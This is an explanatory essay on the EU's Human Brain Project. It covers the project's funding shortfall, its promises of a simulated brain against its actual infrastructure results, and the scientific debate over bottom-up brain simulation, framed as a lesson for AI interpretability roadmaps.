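# The Human Brain Project: its promises, its results and what they suggest for AI interpretability roadmaps

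## What the Human Brain Project was and how it was paid for

The Human Brain Project (HBP) was a European Union research programme that ran from 1 October 2013 to 30 September 2023. Its members built computing tools for brain research. Its founders also wanted to simulate an entire human brain on a supercomputer, but the project never did. More than 500 researchers at 155 institutions in 19 countries took part, according to *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, a brochure the project published as it closed. The project began with a headline budget of €1 billion and ended with €607 million. During those years, hundreds of neuroscientists protested against it and its board removed its leaders.

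Outside neuroscience, the HBP interests people who work on AI interpretability, the attempt to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings. Those workings consist of billions of numbers set by training rather than by hand. Some researchers and companies have published ambitious plans for this work, with target dates. It is too early to judge these plans by their results, so people look for precedents among older projects whose leaders also set out to explain a very complicated system from the inside.

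### Neurons, synapses and simulations

A neuron is a nerve cell that passes on signals as brief electrical pulses. A synapse is a junction where one neuron acts on another, usually by releasing a chemical. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which. An HBP map of one area of the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, has about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses, or about 8,000 synapses per neuron.

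A brain simulation is a computer program that uses equations for neurons and their connections to calculate, in very small time steps, how activity in one place changes activity elsewhere. Modellers can give each neuron its measured shape and electrical properties, or they can use a few equations for the average activity of a whole region, which takes far less computing power. In bottom-up simulation, they build a circuit from measured parts and see what activity results, without first assuming what the circuit is for.

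### Henry Markram and the Blue Brain Project

The HBP's simulation plan came from Henry Markram, a neurobiologist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL). In May 2005 he launched the Blue Brain Project there with IBM. His team wanted to build a bottom-up simulation of one neocortical column of a rat, a small block of the brain's outer layer that holds many thousands of neurons and that some neuroscientists regard as a working unit. By July 2009 he was speaking publicly about building a whole brain in a supercomputer.

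He made the scientific case for his proposal in Physics Today's *Europe to invest billions in multinational science initiatives*, while it was still competing for EU money. He argued that researchers were very far from understanding the brain or any of its nearly 600 diseases, and that what they did know was fragmented. He wanted to integrate that knowledge, which he said biologists could not have tried to do before supercomputers.

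Frégnac and Laurent (2014), in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, trace the HBP to Blue Brain and to a line of EU projects that brought neuroscientists together with physicists and computer scientists. (Both men are neuroscientists who had joined the HBP effort and then became critics of it.) Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024), in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, a review for the European Commission, describe the same origins and name three of the earlier projects: FACETS, Brain-i-Nets and BrainScaleS. Members of these projects worked on brain simulation and on neuromorphic computing, which means building hardware whose circuits imitate neurons. Such projects were small compared with the HBP. According to Frégnac and Laurent, they received at most €12 million over four years, balanced between neuroscience and the technical fields.

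Markram coordinated the HBP from Lausanne and sat on its three-member executive committee until February 2015, when the project's board voted to dissolve the committee.

### The flagship competition

An institute's project could grow into a ten-year European one because the European Commission, the EU's executive, was looking for something of that size. In 2009 it proposed a new kind of research funding for "flagships", each of which would spend about €100 million a year for about ten years on one ambitious goal. The funding was part of the Future and Emerging Technologies (FET) programme, which then belonged to the EU's research on information and communication technology. A brain project therefore had to compete as a computing project, which partly explains why supercomputers, chips and robots were so prominent in the HBP's plans.

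The European Commission's *FET Flagships* (2014), a staff document written in the HBP's first year, describes the competition. The Commission consulted researchers in early 2010, opened a call in July, received 21 eligible proposals and chose six as pilots. Each pilot team got about €1.5 million, according to *Commission Selects Six Future and Emerging Technologies (FET) Projects*, and had a year from June 2011 to write a full blueprint. The other five pilots covered graphene (a form of carbon one atom thick), robot companions, sensors that need no external power, individualised medicine, and understanding and managing social systems.

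A second call followed in July 2012. A panel of scientists, industrialists and policy advisers judged the proposals on their scientific and technical excellence, the soundness of their plans and their expected value to Europe's science, economy and society. On 28 January 2013 the Commission announced that the graphene project and the HBP had won.

In the staff document, dated September 2014, the Commission called the selection process a success, although neuroscientists had written a letter of protest two months earlier. Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who had no part in the HBP, sees a problem in the incentives. He told Nature, in a feature that Scientific American reprinted as *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, that he doubts the project would have won funding without an extravagantly ambitious goal. That is one scientist's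 opinion after the fact, but it fits a contest in which six teams each had a year to describe a grand challenge and only two could win.

### Tools and hypotheses

The record of the first grant in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes more modest aims than the headline goal. In the opening phase, the members had to design and release first versions of six computing platforms. One would gather the world's scattered brain data, another would turn such data into models and simulations, and a third would supply the supercomputing. A medical platform would let researchers search hospital records for signs of disease, and the last two covered neuromorphic hardware and virtual robots controlled by brain models. These platforms are research infrastructure, meaning shared equipment and services, here mostly digital, that many groups use for their own purposes, as they would a telescope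 or a particle accelerator.

Building infrastructure is tool-driven research. The team's first aim is to produce an instrument, a data set or a piece of software, and it expects other scientists to bring many of the questions. In hypothesis-driven research, a team starts with a claim that could turn out to be false, for instance that one type of neuron sets the rhythm of deep sleep, and asks for money to test it. The two kinds of work need to be judged differently. A good experiment is successful even if it shows that the claim is false, whereas a tool has to help its users learn something they could not have learned without it. That can take years to show, and a funder may find it hard to tell a tool that is slow to catch on from one that nobody needs.

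Neuroscientists disagree about how much weight to give to gathering data and building tools, and how much to testing hypotheses. John Ngai, who directs the BRAIN Initiative, a large American programme to develop tools for brain research, thinks an emphasis on gathering data is defensible, especially when the steps towards a major goal are uncertain. Frégnac and Laurent accept that large simulations and databases are essential to modern science, but hold that these give no understanding unless researchers use them to test hypotheses. They point to CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, where physicists use giant shared instruments to test carefully constructed hypotheses. On that view, having hypotheses ready when the tool is finished matters more than choosing between tools and hypotheses.

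### Who was to pay

The Commission split each flagship into a core project and partnering projects. It paid for the core project, a single consortium that maintained the roadmap and led the science. The partnering projects were associated studies that had to find their own money from national or regional agencies or private sources, then apply to the core consortium for admission. The Commission expected each of the two parts to make up about half of the total.

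No one had committed to funding the second half of the budget, which Frégnac and Laurent described in 2014 as "entirely hypothetical". It depended on scientists across Europe winning national grants and then being willing to accept the HBP's terms. The 2014 protest therefore threatened the budget as well as the project's reputation, because the signatories pledged to stay out of the planned call for partnering projects.

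The Commission's half of the funding was not certain either, because its rules did not let it commit ten years of money at once. It signed a framework agreement with the consortium that set out the long-term plan but carried no budget. The money came through specific grant agreements, most of them for two years, and before each one the consortium had to submit a new proposal and pass a review. The Commission saw this as an advantage because the consortium could revise its roadmap and change its membership at every renewal. Amunts, Ebell and colleagues (2016), who were part of the project, add in *The Human Brain Project* that the renewals also made it possible to drop partners who had not contributed as expected. The two sides signed the first specific agreement after its period had begun and backdated the funding to 1 April 2016, as Nanowerk's *Human Brain Project receives 89 million euros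 from the European Commission* reported.

The main dates and the EU's grants were these:

| Date | Event or funding phase | EU money |
|---|---|---|
| May 2005 | Markram launches the Blue Brain Project | |
| July 2010 | Commission opens the flagship competition | |
| June 2011 to May 2012 | Six pilot teams write their blueprints | about €1.5 million each |
| January 2013 | Commission chooses the HBP and graphene | |
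| October 2013 to March 2016 | Ramp-up phase | €54 million |
| July 2014 | Neuroscientists send their open letter | |
| February 2015 | Board dissolves the executive committee | |
| April 2016 to March 2018 | First specific grant | €89 million |
| January 2018 | Additional grant for computing and data storage | €25 million |
| April 2018 to March 2020 | Second specific grant | €88 million |
| April 2020 to September 2023 | Third and last specific grant | €150 million |

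The ramp-up phase, the HBP's first 30 months, cost the EU about €22 million a year. The specific grants that followed provided €43 million to €45 million a year, a little below the €50 million the Commission had said it expected to provide. The last phase had a narrower scope. Research Professional News' *Decade-long research and innovation project will narrow its focus* listed its three scientific areas as brain networks, their role in consciousness, and artificial neural nets.

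### From €1 billion to €607 million

So the €1 billion was a planning figure, but Frégnac and Laurent remarked that most observers took the HBP for a €1 billion initiative of the Commission. CORDIS's *Flagships of Science*, the EU's news item on the winners, described an investment of "up to one billion euro over ten years", with little in its opening lines about who would provide it.

The project received €607 million including partner contributions, of which €406 million came from the EU, according to the notice for the *Final Human Brain Project Summit*. Pipa and colleagues describe the whole €607 million as EU funding in the official assessment, but that must be a mistake, because the five EU grants in the table add up to exactly €406 million.

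The project's funding fell €393 million short of the plan. The EU's share of that gap was about €94 million. The other €299 million or so, roughly three quarters, was money the Commission had hoped to attract from national governments and private funders. This calculation is rough because "partner contributions" could mean the budgets of partnering projects, the staff time and equipment that the core institutions put in themselves, or a mixture. If the contributions include much of the institutions' own input, the partnering half fell further short than these figures suggest.

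The number of partnering projects is also uncertain. Amunts and colleagues put it at about 120 in 2016, while the project's closing brochure gives 76. Slides from the Human Brain Project (2016) list 121 "research collaborations" with outside groups, which sounds like a looser category and may explain the difference. The same slides show that a joint call by national funding agencies in 2015, two years into the HBP, brought in the first six partnering projects.

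The missing money mattered most for the infrastructure. Katrin Amunts, who became the HBP's scientific research director, and her colleagues reported in 2016 that the partnering scheme was working well for research, where scientists proposed their own projects. Outside money for building a large shared facility was harder to find. They also wrote that the core project had been neither designed nor funded to deliver such a facility on its own, at the scale and reliability that outside users would need. They were counting on the member countries for that.

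## What the proposals and public statements promised

The grant the Commission signed in 2013 was for six computing platforms, but most people who heard of the project that year heard about a simulated brain. Both descriptions came from the project's founders. Between 2008 and 2013 they said they would simulate a human brain, build new computing machines, find better treatments for brain disease and develop technology that works like the brain. They gave dates for only a few of these goals, and they were usually more careful in what they told funders and colleagues than in what they told the public.

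### A simulated brain

The ten-year forecast predates the project. In *Out of the Blue*, a magazine profile of Markram, Lehrer (2008) quoted him as saying "In ten years, this computer will be talking to us" and treated the remark as one of his grandiose conjectures.

Markram repeated the forecast to a much larger audience in July 2009, at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford. "We can do it within 10 years," he said in his talk, *A brain in a supercomputer* (2009), referring to a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain. He added that if the team succeeded, it would send TED a hologram in ten years to talk to the audience. He called the work so far, a simulation of one column of rodent cortex with about 10,000 neurons, a proof of concept. He said the human neocortex has about a million such modules, so by his own figures the team still had to scale up about a millionfold, even before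 allowing for the differences between a rodent and a person.

The flagship proposal of 20 October 2010, written for the Commission, was more ambiguous about its goal. The Human Brain Project team wrote that its main goal was to "pave the way to simulating the complete human brain", but two sentences later it aimed to "completely solve the technological challenges" of simulating the brain down to the molecular level. The second aim is more ambitious, because a team that had completely solved the challenges would be ready to run a simulation, while one that had only paved the way might be far from ready. The team planned to build models of rat, mouse, cat and monkey brains on the way to the human one, and gave no date for any of them. Its test of success was that the models should behave as real neurons, circuits and brains do in experiments.

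By 2012, when the pilot team's full blueprint was due to the Commission, the official goal had become more modest. On a web page from after the project closed, the Human Brain Project (HBP) quotes its 2012 goal, which was to "lay the technical foundation for a new model of ICT-based brain research" (ICT is information and communication technology). The rest of the sentence is about integrating data and catalysing a community effort towards new understanding, treatments and computing, and does not mention a simulation. The project also says there that it "has delivered", which is easy to defend because almost any useful software or data set could count as part of a foundation.

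Markram was much bolder when writing for general readers. In *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron*, published in Scientific American in June 2012, he wrote that scientists "could be running the first simulations of the human brain" by the end of the decade. Eventually, he wrote, there would be a working model of the brain that "reproduces it accurately from the whole brain down to the level of molecules".

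Markram stated the limits much further down the article. The supercomputers of 2012 could simulate a rat brain of 200 million neurons in cellular detail, he wrote, but a human brain of 89 billion would need an exascale machine, which performs a quintillion (10^18) operations a second. Even then, a molecular-level simulation of the human brain would be "beyond our reach". The 2020 date therefore applied at best to a human brain in cellular detail, and his claim about molecular detail had no date. A reader who combined the two claims would have expected a molecular-level simulation by 2020, which Markram had not claimed.

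Each prediction also put the simulated brain eight to ten years away, so the expected date kept getting later. The 2008 remark pointed to 2018, the TED talk to 2019 and the magazine article to about 2020. According to the Nature feature that Scientific American reprinted, Markram later said that the HBP itself could simulate the brain at a cellular level within a decade. The project began in October 2013, so that meant 2023.

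### Machines, medicine and robots

The project's claims about computing became more practical over time. In the 2010 proposal, the Human Brain Project team promised to design and build an exascale supercomputer, and estimated that complete brain models would need machines at least a thousand times more powerful than the largest at the time. By June 2012, Markram expected others to build such computers and the consortium to configure one for brain simulation.

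The Human Brain Project's most concrete promise, made in a description of its submitted proposal, was to open its platforms to the research community within thirty months (Human Brain Project, 2013). It also said that a "significant and steadily growing" share of the budget would go to groups outside the original consortium, working on themes of their own choosing. The launch announcement in October 2013, which the Italian supercomputing centre Cineca carried as *The Human Brain Project has begun*, also gave the scientists thirty months to finish the platforms.

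The founders' claims about medicine went beyond the work they scheduled. Markram told his TED audience that two billion people were affected by mental disorder and that he thought his team could find "very concrete solutions" for treating them. Under the more detailed 2010 proposal, the team would link hospitals and clinical research centres, collect their data and look for new signs of disease. In the longer term it would build realistic models of Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease, schizophrenia and depression, then simulate the action of drugs on them. It expected this to lead to a "drastic reduction" in the use of animals in research. Testing drugs this way required a simulated brain, but searching hospital records for patterns did not.

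The proposal made its least restrained claims about brain-like technology. It described robots with "genuine intelligence" that would work as domestic helpers, carers, butlers and personal educators, and might even help with remote surgery. It also described a much humbler first step, a biologically detailed model that could steer round obstacles or remember where a reward was, which it said would be "a major breakthrough for the project and for brain science". Outsiders could have checked that milestone if the proposal had given a date for it.

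The table lists the main claims, with the date when each was due and a way to check it.

| Kind | Claim | Source | Due | How an outsider could check | How firmly put |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated brain | Detailed, realistic model of the human brain | Markram, July 2009 | July 2019 | Ask to see it run (or to meet the hologram) | "We can do it" |
| Simulated brain | Technology to simulate the brain down to molecules | Human Brain Project, October 2010 | None | Compare the models with laboratory data | "aims to completely solve" |
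| Simulated brain | First simulations of a human brain | Scientific American, June 2012 | About 2020 | See whether anyone has run one, and in what detail | "could" |
| Simulated brain | Working model accurate down to molecules | Scientific American, June 2012 | "Eventually" | Give it a virtual body and see what it can do | "we will have" |
| Computing machines | Exascale supercomputer | Human Brain Project, October 2010 | None | Measure its speed | "will" |
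| Computing machines | Platforms open to outside users | Human Brain Project, 2013 | March 2016, thirty months after the start | Apply for access and use them | "will" |
| Medical gains | Drug simulation and far fewer animal experiments | Human Brain Project, October 2010 | None | Look for drugs found this way and count laboratory animals | "will" |
| Medical gains | Personalised treatment of brain disease | European Commission, January 2013 | "Ultimately" | Clinical trials | A distant aim |
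| Brain-like technology | Genuinely intelligent robots | Human Brain Project, October 2010 | "In the longer term" | Score them on tests for animals and people | "will lay the foundations" |
| Brain-like technology | Systems with brain-like intelligence | European Commission, January 2013 | None | No obvious test | "clearing the road" |

Only three of the ten claims had a date. Two of those were about simulating a brain, and Markram qualified both, with "if we do succeed" in 2009 and "could" in 2012. The third, that the platforms would open, was the least exciting of the ten but the only one with a date, a simple test and firm wording.

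### The version the public heard

The bold wording reached the most people. In July 2009 BBC News ran the headline *Artificial brain '10 years away'* over a story that began with Markram's claim that a detailed, functional artificial human brain could be built within the decade. The TED talk had about 1.5 million views on a transcript site that stopped updating in January 2020.

The ambitious description of the project also reached specialists. In *Europe gives 2bn euros to science* (2013), the Federation of European Neuroscience Societies (FENS) reported the award to its members and said that the HBP would attempt to build "a computer-based copy of a human brain". Abbott's news story for Nature, *Billion-euro brain simulation and graphene projects win European funds* (2013), described "efforts to model the whole brain".

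The European Commission's announcement, *Graphene and Human Brain Project win largest research excellence award in history* (2013), was somewhere in between. In it, officials described a facility for developing "the most detailed model of the brain", which need not be a complete model. But they also wrote that the project's results "will facilitate better diagnosis", and Neelie Kroes, the Commission vice-president responsible, said that Europe's position depended on "thinking the unthinkable".

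The cautious wording appeared mainly in documents for specialists. *Introducing the Human Brain Project*, written while the HBP was still a candidate for funding, proposed in its abstract a research platform that would integrate what scientists know about the brain, and models that simulations could validate. That is close to what the Commission eventually funded.

### Why the founders promised so much

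Markram was already making ten-year forecasts when the Commission opened its flagship competition, which rewarded him for continuing to make them. In July 2009, the month of the TED talk, *European Challenges & Flagships 2020 and beyond* (2009), a report by the Commission's advisory group on information technology (ISTAG), recommended that flagships aim at "unprecedented scientific discoveries".

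The Commission then asked researchers for ideas and discussed them at a meeting in January 2010. Its report of the meeting, *FET Flagship Infoday* (2010), criticized many of the ideas as too narrow or not goal-oriented enough. Markram's entry set a broad, clear goal. He called simulating the human brain "the ultimate challenge for mankind". Karlheinz Meier of Heidelberg University also submitted an entry, proposing to build a neuromorphic computing facility and run it as a shared European service, much as the HBP later ran its platforms. By October Meier was an executive co-director of the HBP, and his facility had become part of a plan to simulate the brain.

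The Commission's four criteria were ambition, impact, integration and plausibility. In January 2010 ambition meant that the goal should be "a breakthrough". In the draft text of the call, the European Commission's *FET Flagship Initiative Preparatory Actions*, this became "a visionary breakthrough", and goals were to be "visionary and highly ambitious". The final work programme of the European Commission (2010) kept the word "visionary". The Commission defined plausibility as whether the areas of research could fit into a well-defined roadmap with reasonable milestones, so a team could meet this criterion with a sensible plan for an unreachable goal. The pilot teams had to assess the feasibility of their own plans, but other people would have been more likely to find them infeasible.

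Few of the final judges knew the subject well. Stefan Theil's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* (Scientific American, 2015) reported that a secret jury of 25 experts picked the winners, with at least one neuroscientist and the rest from other fields. Theil also interviewed Christoph Ebell, who became the HBP's executive director after the change of leadership. Ebell described a "feedback loop" in which someone at a meeting asks for more exciting wording, the applicants promise more, and soon everyone, including the scientists, repeats it. He said Markram "told them exactly what they wanted to hear". Ebell had an interest in blaming the previous leadership and the funders, but his account fits the Commission's own documents.

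Timothy O'Leary's remark that the HBP might not have won without a "ridiculously ambitious goal" therefore has some support, though it is hard to prove from a contest with two winners. The other winner, the graphene project, is the obvious counterexample. Its goal of turning a known material into products was less speculative, and a commentator in Prospect's *Why we shouldn’t map the brain* thought the project "played it very safe". Officials still announced it in grand terms, presenting graphene as a successor to plastics that might replace silicon. Perhaps a project needed to promise a transformed economy but did not need a scientific moonshot. It is harder to see how a brain project could have promised economic change without a moonshot in 2010, when it had no product close to market.

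*Head start*, a Nature editorial of 7 November 2013, also favoured a grand goal. It compared the HBP with the American BRAIN Initiative, whose first proposers had wanted to record every neuron in the human brain. Nature's editors agreed with other scientists who had rejected that goal as inappropriate, but worried that without another on the scale of the Apollo programme, the Americans might struggle to keep the political support that large projects need.

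### Whether infrastructure was the real promise

HBP scientists have defended the project by saying that infrastructure was the plan all along. In a statement for The Atlantic's *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019), published ten years to the day after the TED talk, Katrin Amunts said that the research infrastructure was "an idea which was proposed at the outset of the project". The early documents support her, and no contract required the project to deliver a simulated human brain by 2023. Markram's entry of January 2010 already described a facility for building brain models, and most of the 2010 proposal is organised around planned facilities. According to CORDIS, the first grant called only for the platforms and such things as a community of users and some pilot studies.

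Journalists did not invent all of the stronger claims. Markram said "within 10 years" on stage and wrote "down to the level of molecules" under his own name. Similar wording also appeared in official papers after the launch. According to Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *HBP FPA*, a partner's summary of the long-term framework agreement, the platforms were to provide "high-fidelity reconstructions of the mouse and human brains". In September 2015, months after the board had dissolved Markram's executive committee, the Human Brain Project (2015) showed its funders slides that listed a "working simulation of the brain" among the things it would develop. The project had contracted to build infrastructure, but its stated reason for building it was still the simulation.

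Markram has since narrowed what he meant by a simulation. He told The Atlantic that he had never intended it to do much of anything, and that he saw it as a test bed where scientists could try out hypotheses without experimenting on animals. The 2012 article partly supports him, because he compared the simulator to a large telescope on which researchers would book time. But he also described a much more ambitious goal in that article. He wrote that the "litmus test" would come when the team gave the virtual brain a virtual body, because only then could they teach it skills and "judge if it is truly intelligent".

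Nature's editors defended the project on different grounds. They took its goal to be a simulated brain within ten years and accepted that it might fail, "at least at the desired degree of sophistication", but thought it worth supporting because the risk was spread over 15 subprojects. Some of these would "inevitably" add to neuroscience, and some would advance information technology, which was the Commission's original aim. This is a reasonable argument for funding a collection of research projects, but a weaker one for funding the HBP in particular. Any €1 billion spread over 15 sensible subprojects would add something to neuroscience, and the editors did not compare the HBP with other uses of the money. They also expected major breakthroughs to keep coming from individual laboratories.

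It is much harder to establish whether the scientists who joined believed in the goal. The 2010 proposal lists Andreas Herz, a computational neuroscientist in Munich, as one of the leading scientists working on the initiative. Five years later Herz was on the committee that mediated between the HBP and its critics, and he told Theil that the real problem was the EU's decision-making. The listing is evidence that he was willing to take part in 2010, but he could have had many reasons, such as faith in the simulation, an interest in modelling tools or the hope of a grant. Eilon Vaadia, who directed a brain research centre at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, told Theil "None of us believe that what he's promised can be done", but he said so in 2015, when the project was already in trouble. To learn what the members expected when they signed up, a historian would need their letters and emails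 from 2010 to 2013.

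## The scientific dispute over simulating a brain from its parts

In published arguments about the project's goal, supporters and critics agreed that neuroscience needs computer models. They disagreed about whether researchers could learn how a brain works by simulating one from its parts, and about whether biologists had measured enough of the parts to try.

Bottom-up modellers start with parts as small as ion channels, which let electric charge in and out of a neuron. Top-down modellers start with a known ability of the brain, such as holding a phone number in mind, and work out what kind of circuit could produce it (Gerstner et al., 2012). The HBP's founders bet mainly on the bottom-up approach.

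### The case for assembling a brain

In Scientific American, Markram (2012) described bottom-up simulation as a repeated cycle. His team would gather all the data it could find about a circuit, write the biological rules into a program, run it and compare the output with laboratory measurements. If the two disagreed, the team would recheck the data and revise the rules; otherwise it would add detail and extend the model to a larger part of the brain. A working model would have to combine findings about genes, cells and circuits that specialists usually study separately. Building it would show where measurements conflicted or were missing, which would help laboratories choose their next experiments.

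Markram also expected to fill some of the gaps by prediction. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* (2019) argues that experiments alone will probably never produce a complete map of the brain, so modellers have to find general principles, such as how ion channels are spread over a neuron's surface and where synapses form. If the principles are correct, a program can use them to generate the parts that nobody has measured.

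A working model would let researchers do experiments that are impossible in tissue. To find out what a gene does, biologists often breed mice that lack it, which is slow and fails if the embryos can't survive without it. Markram wanted biologists to switch off a virtual gene in simulated human brains of different ages instead, and to repeat the experiment under as many conditions as they liked.

*The scientific case for brain simulations* (2019), by Einevoll, Destexhe and eight other HBP members, makes a more limited argument. It distinguishes a model, which is a set of equations with all parameter values specified, from a simulator, which is the software that runs it. Two of the HBP's main simulators, NEURON and NEST, can run many different models, and both had already been in development for more than 25 years. According to the paper, the HBP aimed less to model particular brain areas than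 to build simulators that scientists could keep using after 2023.

Supporters of brain simulation argue that scientists need simulators because nobody can work out by reasoning alone what thousands of connected neurons will do. Biologists understand single neurons fairly well, thanks to equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the pulse in a squid's nerve fibre, but they understand networks of neurons poorly. Weather forecasters have a similar problem. They know the physics of small parcels of air but want to predict storms thousands of kilometres across, so they use simulations. A brain simulator should likewise predict whatever instruments can measure, from the pulses of single neurons to the electrical signals that electrodes pick up on the scalp.

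Neuroscientists can also use simulators to test their statistical methods for interpreting recordings, such as methods for working out which of several nearby neurons produced a given pulse. Few critics would dispute this use. Neuroscientists can rarely check the answers in a living brain, but in a simulation they know what every neuron did, so they can run a method on simulated recordings and see whether it gives the right result. This works even if the simulated circuit does not match any real brain in detail.

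How faithful a simulation must be therefore depends on its purpose. Farisco, Kotaleski and Evers (2018), in *Large-Scale Brain Simulation and Disorders of Consciousness*, list five kinds in order of biological fidelity. The most faithful could be connected to a living brain or body, where it might do the job of the part it copies. The least faithful only shows that some hardware can handle a very large network, and is not meant to match any biological data. The other three are models of a single brain system that reproduce its exact function, models of a single system that do not, and simplified models of the whole brain. Two people who both support "simulating the human brain" could mean very different kinds of simulation.

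### The missing connectome

Frégnac and Laurent objected that modellers had no detailed connectome, so they did not know which neurons to connect in their simulations. They also pointed out that laboratories had collected data under different conditions and had no common format for describing it, so even existing measurements were hard to combine.

Markram had already answered the first point in 2012. He agreed that nobody could measure all of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections and said his team did not intend to. Instead, it would look for the rules by which a developing brain wires itself and apply them in a computer. A fetus builds a brain from its genes without a wiring diagram, so in principle a set of rules is enough. He thought finding the rules was far easier than mapping the connections they produce. His team had already built its model of a rat's cortical column this way,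 letting virtual neurons connect only in the ways that real ones do.

Work on the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* suggests that simulating a brain takes more than a map of its connections. The worm is about a millimetre long, and the adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues published its wiring diagram, with about 5,000 chemical synapses, which they had traced by hand through electron-microscope images of very thin slices. Yet when the HBP began 27 years later, nobody could turn the diagram into a virtual worm that behaved normally.

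The images show where the synapses are but not how strong they are, and often not whether they excite or inhibit the next cell. They also miss the chemical signals that drift between cells without crossing a synapse, and most of the neurons' electrical properties. Modellers have since built virtual worms that crawl, but they have to tune many of the unknown numbers until the activity looks right. A human brain has nearly 300 million times as many neurons as the worm.

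The worm shows that Markram's rules had to predict much more than a connectome. This does not refute him, because the rules were supposed to predict the properties of cells as well as their connections. Einevoll and colleagues concede that neuroscientists lack data on how strong synapses are and how they change with experience. They call the first large models "plausible skeleton models" from which to start exploring.

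### Simulating without a hypothesis

Frégnac and Laurent thought the purpose of a simulation was to test hypotheses. Their main criticism was that no one had formulated any biological hypotheses for the HBP's simulations to test.

Einevoll and colleagues reply that a simulator is a tool for testing many hypotheses about brain function, so it should not contain one itself. They compare it with calculus. Isaac Newton had hypotheses about how masses attract each other and how a force changes motion. He invented calculus to work out what shape of planetary orbit they implied, then compared the answer with observations. If the orbits had come out wrong, he could have changed the hypotheses and kept the calculus. Similarly, each model run on a simulator is a hypothesis about how a circuit works, and scientists can discard it without discarding the simulator.

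This is a good answer to the charge that a tool must have a hypothesis built in, but the comparison with Newton also supports the critics. Newton already had hypotheses and needed the mathematics to test them, whereas Einevoll and colleagues say that neuroscience has no well-grounded theory of how millions of neurons work together. They do give one example of rival ideas that a simulator could help compare. In the traditional account, the brain processes sensory signals mostly in one direction, from simple features to complex ones. In predictive coding, it constantly predicts sensory input and uses feedback to correct its predictions. Researchers could model each and see which better predicts the recordings. The HBP could have organised its simulations around a few comparisons like this.

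The reply also defends a more modest project than the one Markram described. He wanted a single "unifying" model containing everything known about the brain, and he thought its behaviour would emerge from its parts. If researchers need one correct model, they have to know what would count as correct, and the calculus comparison does not help them decide that.

### Similar rhythms from different circuits

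A model can also produce the right activity through the wrong mechanism. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) showed how easily this happens in one of the smallest circuits that biologists know well, a cluster of nerve cells in the lobster's stomach system. Three types of cell in the cluster fire bursts of pulses in a fixed order, producing a steady rhythm.

The team reduced this circuit to three model neurons joined by seven synapses. It gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to a level at which the synapse practically dictates the receiving cell's voltage. It also chose five versions of the first neuron, five of the second and six of the third, because real cells of the same type differ. Then it simulated every combination. Four of the synapses had five possible strengths and three had six, so the number of circuits was

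5⁴ × 6³ × (5 × 5 × 6) = 20,250,000.

The team compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 4,047,375 of the circuits, or 20%, the three cells burst in the right order. The team then applied a stricter test, which required 15 features of each rhythm, such as the length of the bursts and the gaps between them, to fall within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. The 452,516 circuits that passed made up 2.2% of the total.

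The successful circuits had little in common. They included all 150 combinations of neuron versions, and six of the seven synapses took every strength the team had tried, including zero. The seventh was nearly always weak, as it is in real lobsters. Within groups of a few hundred circuits whose rhythms were within 10% of each other on all 15 features, most of the synapses still covered the full range.

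A modeller who built one of these circuits would have found that it matched the animal extremely well, but could not have told from this whether the synapse strengths were right. Modellers also can't solve this problem by searching all the possibilities in a larger circuit, because the simulations took several months for seven synapses, and each extra synapse with five possible strengths would multiply the work by five.

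The result is also a problem for anyone who pools measurements from many animals. Prinz and colleagues concluded that a circuit's output depends on the combination of its properties, so a change in one can make up for a change in another. If each animal has its own combination, a model built from the averages of hundreds of animals might not behave like any of them.

Other researchers have questioned how far this applies to living circuits. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used experiments and models to examine the conclusion that animals build their circuits with widely varying parameters. Prinz and colleagues themselves called their models only semi-realistic, and noted that fewer circuits might pass if they also had to respond properly to the chemicals that adjust the rhythm in a live animal. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than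 intrinsic conductances*, a later study of the same circuit, started from 100 parameter sets with similar outputs and found that the rhythm tolerated changes in the synapses better than changes in the neurons' own properties. Some parameters therefore matter more than others, but a modeller still cannot tell from a good match which set is the animal's own.

Einevoll and colleagues accept most of this. They describe the search for a good model as a "biological imitation game", in which the best models are those whose predictions most resemble real recordings. They expect a group of similar models to do equally well and the group to shrink as experiments accumulate. Testing models on several kinds of signal at once should shrink the group faster.

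Bottom-up modellers can also reply that Prinz and colleagues varied the numbers freely and kept whatever worked, whereas a bottom-up team takes its numbers from measurements of the parts and only then looks at what the whole circuit does. A match with the real circuit's activity is then much better evidence, provided the numbers really did come from measurements and the activity is hard to get in other ways. In *How Blue is the Sky?*, Frégnac (2021) doubts the second condition. Blue Brain's researchers were encouraged when waves of activity appeared in their detailed model, as they do in living cortex, but he points out that other modellers had found similar patterns in large networks whatever the level of biological detail. He adds that in living brains, different mixtures of excitation and inhibition can make a neuron fire the same pulses.

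### Whether a copy would explain anything

Even a perfect computer copy of a brain might be as hard to understand as the original. Yadin Dudai, a neuroscientist, and Kathinka Evers, a philosopher, discussed this problem in the journal Neuron in 2014, while both were working in the HBP. According to Segerdahl (2014), a colleague of Evers at Uppsala University, they asked whether being able to simulate a brain function means understanding it.

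Supporters of simulation like to quote a line that the physicist Richard Feynman left on his blackboard: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Taken literally, the line means that creating something is necessary for understanding it, but not that it is sufficient. Einevoll and colleagues use the line to claim only that understanding will remain limited until scientists can build models that behave like real brains.

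A copy would still be much easier to experiment on than a brain. Researchers could record every neuron in it, stop it, change one connection and run it again from the same state. But they would have to check that the real brain responds in the same way. In *Flagship Afterthoughts* (2023), Frégnac asked whether there was any reason to expect a digital model to adapt to damage as a real brain does. He wanted targeted experiments on living brains before anyone relied on the virtual ones.

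Evers thinks that copying the brain alone would leave out too much. A brain constantly interacts with a body and a social world, which change it, so in her view scientists have to simulate an "experienced brain". Markram's plan to give the virtual brain a virtual body partly addressed this, but simulating a social life is a much larger task, and nobody had said what data it would need.

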